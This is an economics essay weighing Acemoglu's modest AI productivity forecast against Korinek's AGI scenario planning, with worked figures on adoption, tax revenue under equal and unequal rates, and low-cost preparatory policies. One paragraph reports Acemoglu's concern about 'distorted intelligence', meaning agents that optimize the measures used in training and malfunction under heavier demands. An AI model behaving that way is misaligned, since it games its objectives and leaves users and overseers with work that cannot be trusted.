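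AI's clearest effect on GDP so far comes from building data centers. Construction and equipment count toward GDP as soon as companies pay for them, whether or not the data center makes another business more productive. Imports reduce the effect, because GDP includes only domestic production. If a company spends $100 on a server and $80 of that pays for foreign parts, the purchase directly adds only $20 to US GDP.

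According to Carollo and colleagues, investment in data centers has risen sharply and will probably keep rising. Demand from data centers has raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips. These increases, along with higher software prices, have pushed up overall inflation.

Business adoption is growing but remains shallow. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, according to Census Bureau surveys that Korinek and colleagues cite. These firms employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms adopt sooner. Carollo and colleagues also found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. A firm counts as a user even if its staff use AI for only a few tasks, so Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does only 10 percent of the work it could affect.

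### Do the inputs from 2023 still hold?

In June 2026, Acemoglu gave Lichtenberg a TFP forecast of about 0.55 percent and said he expected firms to automate about 5 percent of tasks profitably in the near term. Both figures had barely changed after two years of better models. He argued that current models still perform badly on too many aspects of real work, and that large gains would require AI that lets people do things they could not do before. His example of such a new task was the podcast, which greatly expanded the demand for news.

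Acemoglu's figure for cost savings has held up best. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues assume savings of 26 to 36 percent on work done with AI, based on field trials and on firms at the frontier of AI use. Acemoglu's 27 percent is near the low end of that range. A study based on conversations with Claude implies a saving of about 80 percent, but Korinek and colleagues use only about a quarter of that study's logarithmic gain. Their caution seems justified, since time saved in one conversation can be lost when someone has to check the answer or wait for a colleague.

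Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks that AI affects looks much too low for a ten-year forecast. Korinek and colleagues put the share at 14 percent in mid-2026, using a measure of the tasks for which people already use Claude at work. The measure counts assistance at only half weight and leaves out tasks for which people rarely use Claude. If AI does 10 percent of that work, it already does 1.4 percent of all work in the economy. With their range of savings, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.38 percent so far.

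That would be about half to two-thirds of the gain Acemoglu expects over the whole decade. The calculation is rough, because the 10 percent is a judgment and halving it would halve the result. But unless 10 percent is far too high, AI use would have to stop growing soon for his forecast to come true.

Acemoglu's estimate of the total gain could be far too low even if he is right about the savings. If AI did 12 percent of all work, as in the substantial scenario, his figures for savings and labor costs would give a TFP gain of 1.7 percent, about three times his current estimate.

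## Should AGI scenarios shape fiscal policy now?

Acemoglu explains in essays, talks and interviews why he assumes that AGI will not arrive within ten years. A finance ministry deciding whether to prepare for AGI has to judge those reasons as well as his productivity estimate.

### Why Acemoglu doubts that AGI is near

His most general reason is that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. People can learn from a single example, from trial and error and from one another, and they form hypotheses and test them on a few cases. Machines find patterns in enormous amounts of data. In *Not All Is Well with AI*, slides for a World Bank talk in May, Acemoglu (2026) argues that AGI would be the natural goal if the two kinds of intelligence were alike. Because they differ, he expects machines to work better as complements to people than as substitutes for them.

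A machine can replace workers even if it works differently from them, so the difference alone doesn't support that conclusion. A power loom worked nothing like a weaver, yet it replaced weavers, as Acemoglu's own history describes. Employers care whether a machine delivers the result at a lower cost. The difference in kind is a reason to look for work that AI will keep doing badly, but we can only find out how much of that work there is by testing AI on real work.

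Another reason is that a job consists of many tasks, and replacing a worker means doing nearly all of them reliably. Acemoglu wrote in July 2026 that AI is still far from the reliability and generality this requires (*Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, in the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI*). Suppose a job has ten steps and AI gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 60 percent of the time, so someone has to check the work. In August he told Lichtenberg (2026), "You need to do a lot of detailed babysitting" (*Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*).

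He also expects slow adoption even where the technology works. The essay's example is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997. Takeovers, poor market fit and compatibility problems followed, and consumers gained almost nothing from it for two decades. Acemoglu predicts that AI will fully replace less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years. One unlucky product is weak evidence of how quickly AI will be adopted. But of his reasons, slow adoption matters most for budgets, because governments tax the wages firms actually pay, and those change only when firms change how they work.

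In autumn 2026 Acemoglu raised a new doubt. He suspects that AI companies are building "distorted intelligence", meaning agents that optimize for the measures used in training and malfunction more as people demand more of them. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) replies that an AI could be both superintelligent and distorted, which is what AI safety researchers have long feared. Gans is right, and distortion would delay AGI only if it also kept AI from doing useful work.

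### What agents could do by late 2026

Some of the most detailed evidence on AI agents comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), on work inside the company. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they handled 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

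Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested AI models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. In an earlier trial, AI had failed every task that one Epoch researcher gave it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November, including the successors to both top scorers, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

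These results support Acemoglu's doubt that AI can take over whole jobs, because an assistant that meets two-thirds of the criteria still needs a colleague to find and fix the rest. The results give much less support to a forecast for 2034 or 2036, because success on OpenAI's tasks doubled in seven months. Those tasks come from OpenAI itself, whose staff know the technology better than almost anyone, so other employers will probably get less from the same agents.

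AI's recent results in mathematics don't fit Acemoglu's account of machine intelligence well. Models have solved several famous open problems, which had no existing solutions to copy. Acemoglu acknowledges the achievement and told Lichtenberg that anyone who still regards AI as a "stochastic parrot", a program that only recombines text, has their head in the sand. But mathematics is easy to learn in his sense, because a computer can check a proof. Success there doesn't establish how soon AI will be able to do work whose results nobody can score.

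### Can governments choose a pro-worker AI?

Acemoglu thinks the pursuit of AGI does harm even if it fails, because it draws money and talent away from pro-worker AI. He made this case in *Nature* in August 2026. In a French translation of the essay, *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d’intelligence artificielle générale* (Acemoglu 2026), he writes that automation has been profitable for the companies involved and that many of their leaders believe machines will eventually surpass and replace humanity. In his World Bank slides, he adds that large technology companies make money by selling software to big firms and lack the specialized knowledge needed to build good tools for electricians or teachers.

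Acemoglu does not measure how much effort the pursuit of AGI diverts, and one of his own examples counts against the claim that it does. In his slides, he praises the AI that predicted the structure of almost all known proteins as a complement to human creativity, but that AI came from Google DeepMind, which openly aims at AGI. A tool for teachers would probably also run on the general models that companies build in the hope of reaching AGI.

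In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a more basic objection that a technology's effect on workers depends on the rest of the economy. Fertilizer made farm workers more productive without taking over any of their tasks, but people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms needed fewer workers. Cash machines took over part of a bank teller's job, yet helped teller employment because banks opened more branches. The iPhone later reduced teller employment by letting customers bank without visiting a branch.

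Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) anticipate part of this in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*. They divide technologies into five kinds and call only one unambiguously good for workers, the kind that creates new tasks and so demand for new expertise. Fertilizer belongs to another kind, which makes people more productive at what they already do. Tadepalli's examples therefore do not refute their central claim.

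The objection is stronger against their policies. One of their examples is a tool at the US patent office that finds earlier inventions similar to a new application. They acknowledge that it helps examiners only if the office doesn't use the time saved to employ fewer of them. An agency that awards grants for pro-worker AI would have to predict such decisions.

### The taxes and spending Acemoglu wants

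His main fiscal proposal, that governments tax income from labor and capital more equally, avoids that problem because no one has to classify technologies. In the *Nature* essay, he writes that when a machine and a worker could do a task at similar cost, US tax rules give the machine a cost advantage of 20 to 25 percent. The estimate comes from research he published with Andrea Manera and Restrepo in 2020 on whether the tax code favors automation.

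If a worker and a machine each cost $50,000 before tax, the firm saves $10,000 to $12,500 by choosing the machine. It would choose the machine even if the worker cost 10 percent less before tax. The tax code therefore encourages the so-so automation that Acemoglu and Johnson criticize. Taxing workers and machines equally would discourage it without penalizing machines that are much better than people.

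Tadepalli accepts that changing tax incentives is coherent, but would call it redistribution rather than a way to improve AI. That description is too narrow, because equal taxes would change both who pays the tax and, whenever the choice is close, which machines firms buy.

Acemoglu's other proposals are meant to change what companies develop. In the *Humanist Review* essay, he asks for subsidies for demonstration projects and a tax on digital advertising to weaken the dominant platforms' business model. In *Nature*, he proposes a government AI agency, modeled partly on the US National Institutes of Health, to fund neglected but socially useful research. He also wants legal rules for data markets, so that people with expert knowledge have a reason to produce and sell the data that pro-worker tools need.

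His new book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, also calls for a stronger safety net and more redistribution. But he thinks mass unemployment would threaten more than people's incomes. He told Lichtenberg that liberal democracy could not survive if more than half the population were "jobless, hopeless, feeling dispensable". A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, could replace lost wages but would not by itself restore the role that work gives people.

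In these essays, talks and interviews, Acemoglu does not address whether finance ministries should plan for AGI, and none of these proposals amounts to a position on it. Inferring from his small forecast that budgets should stay as they are requires a further argument about risk.

### Korinek's case for several scenarios

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, published in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development*, Korinek (2023) argues that it would be unwise to base economic plans on a single forecast, because experts disagree about the limits of human ability and nobody knows who is right. Some think people can always move to more complex tasks as machines take over the simpler ones, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. Others think the brain is a kind of computer with a fixed limit, which AI will eventually pass.

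He proposed three scenarios:

- Business as usual: AI automates some office work, and the workers it displaces move to jobs that are on average more productive.
- AGI within 20 years, which he called the baseline.
- AGI within five years, which would mean by the end of 2028.

He gave each a probability of more than 10 percent but stressed his uncertainty. In the model behind the article, wages rise at first in all three scenarios because labor is still scarce, then collapse in the two AGI scenarios as machines become able to do the last remaining tasks. As wages collapse, the same automation makes output grow much faster, so the economy could afford to compensate workers. The model leaves out much that could slow the process, such as regulation, chip shortages, and people's preference for human judges or priests.

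Korinek wants governments to stress-test their institutions against each scenario. Bank supervisors do something similar when they ask whether a bank would survive a severe recession, which is useful to know even if they don't expect one. He also suggests tracking AI's test results, investment in AI and its adoption by firms, because a transformation will show up only late in productivity and employment statistics. Acemoglu, by contrast, relies heavily on the absence of any effect in productivity statistics.

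The probabilities are one economist's judgment, and a ministry can't verify them. But the argument holds even if they are lower, as long as the preparations cost little compared with the damage they would prevent. Governments routinely insure against events less likely than the 14 percent chance that economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave to exceptionally rapid AI progress.

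An ordinary range of growth forecasts does not cover AGI scenarios. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that advises governments, estimated in 2024 that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. The top of that range is ten times Acemoglu's figure, but it still implies only somewhat faster growth in an economy like today's, with most income going to workers.

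### What would happen to tax revenue?

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI, and the labor share is 45 percent instead of 60. If GDP without AI is 100, labor income falls only slightly, from 60 to 59.4 (132 × 0.45), but its share of GDP falls by a quarter.

The table applies illustrative tax rates to this scenario and the modest one. It compares taxing labor income at 25 percent and capital income at 10 percent with taxing both at 19 percent, which raises the same revenue in an economy without AI.

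| GDP without AI = 100 | No AI | Modest | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 101.6 | 132 |
| Labor income | 60 | 60.4 | 59.4 |
| Capital income | 40 | 41.2 | 72.6 |
| Revenue with unequal rates | 19.0 | 19.2 | 22.1 |
| As a share of GDP | 19.0% | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Revenue with a single rate | 19.0 | 19.3 | 25.1 |
| As a share of GDP | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |

In the modest scenario, which is close to Acemoglu's forecast, public finances would barely change. In the extreme one, revenue rises by 16 percent but grows more slowly than the economy. A government would be better off if its costs rose only with prices, but if they grew with GDP, it would have a gap of more than 2 percent of GDP, before paying any benefits to the nearly one in five cognitive workers without a job. Programs that depend on payroll taxes, such as US Social Security, would collect no more than before.

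With a single rate, revenue keeps up with the economy in every column. Acemoglu wants equal taxation because it would discourage wasteful automation, but it would also protect the budget in the extreme scenario, which he considers unlikely. The table omits the effect on investment, which produces much of the growth in that scenario. Nearly doubling the tax on capital income would discourage some of that investment.

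### Cheap plans and costly commitments

Considering the cost of each policy resolves much of the apparent conflict between the two economists. A budget office can add an AGI scenario to its long-term projections for little more than the salaries of a few analysts. Officials can draft tax changes in advance and leave them unused. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank that counts Acemoglu among "the patient" in the debate on AI and jobs, recommends measures that make sense under all the competing predictions. They include better data, and trials of training programs and wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the wages they lose when they have to take a lower-paying job.

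Korinek proposes a basic income that would start with small, inexpensive payments, which governments could increase if necessary. For example, paying $10 a month to each of about 270 million US adults would cost $32 billion a year, or roughly 0.1 percent of GDP, and would create a working payment system. Paying $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or a tenth of GDP. A government would have to be confident that AGI was coming soon to start payments that large now. It would need the same confidence to borrow heavily today because it expected AGI to make the debt easy to repay.

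Acemoglu's doubts about AGI are a strong argument against these large commitments, but not against the small ones, several of which resemble the safety net he supports. He could still object to how planning for AGI affects public debate. IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) quotes his view that the most important tool for steering AI "is not a silver bullet policy" but a change of perspective. Korinek's baseline of AGI within 20 years is the kind of framing that conflicts with this view, since it treats the companies' goal as the normal course of events. A ministry could avoid this problem by including a scenario in which policy steers AI toward new tasks.

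### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, Acemoglu appeared as a signatory of "We Must Act Now," a statement Korinek had organized with the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham. It had more than 200 initial signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days the number was approaching 2,000.

The statement makes only three short points, which Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* prints in full. The first is that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". The second is that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, bringing risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as higher living standards. The third is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore study the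 economics of such AI now, and build institutions to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

The economist John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. His objection applies more to steering AI than to preparing for it, since a stress test doesn't restrict what anyone may build. Korinek's comment on the statement was about preparation. He said that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them a few years, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

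Acemoglu's comments were about the direction of AI development. In the Stanford announcement, he welcomed the call for an "urgent need to redirect AI". On X, he wrote that the current focus on AGI is, "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". He could sign the statement without expecting AGI within the decade, because its signatories say only that AI *may* become radically more powerful.

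Acemoglu's forecasts from that summer show that he had not adopted Korinek's view of the future. Three weeks before the statement, he was still predicting a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent. In the month of its release, he published the essay in which he predicts that AI will replace under 5 percent of work. In August he published the *Nature* essay, whose title is a call to stop talking about AGI.

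Acemoglu has changed his view on a narrower point. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption. That is consistent with a low productivity forecast if he expects so-so automation. In his World Bank slides he also conceded that AI agents have probably raised the cost saving on affected tasks above his original 14.4 percent. His June forecast does not allow for a higher saving. If AI affects 5 percent of tasks, the original saving and his correction for hard tasks already give a productivity gain of 0.58 percent, and a saving of 20 percent would raise the gain to 0.8 percent.
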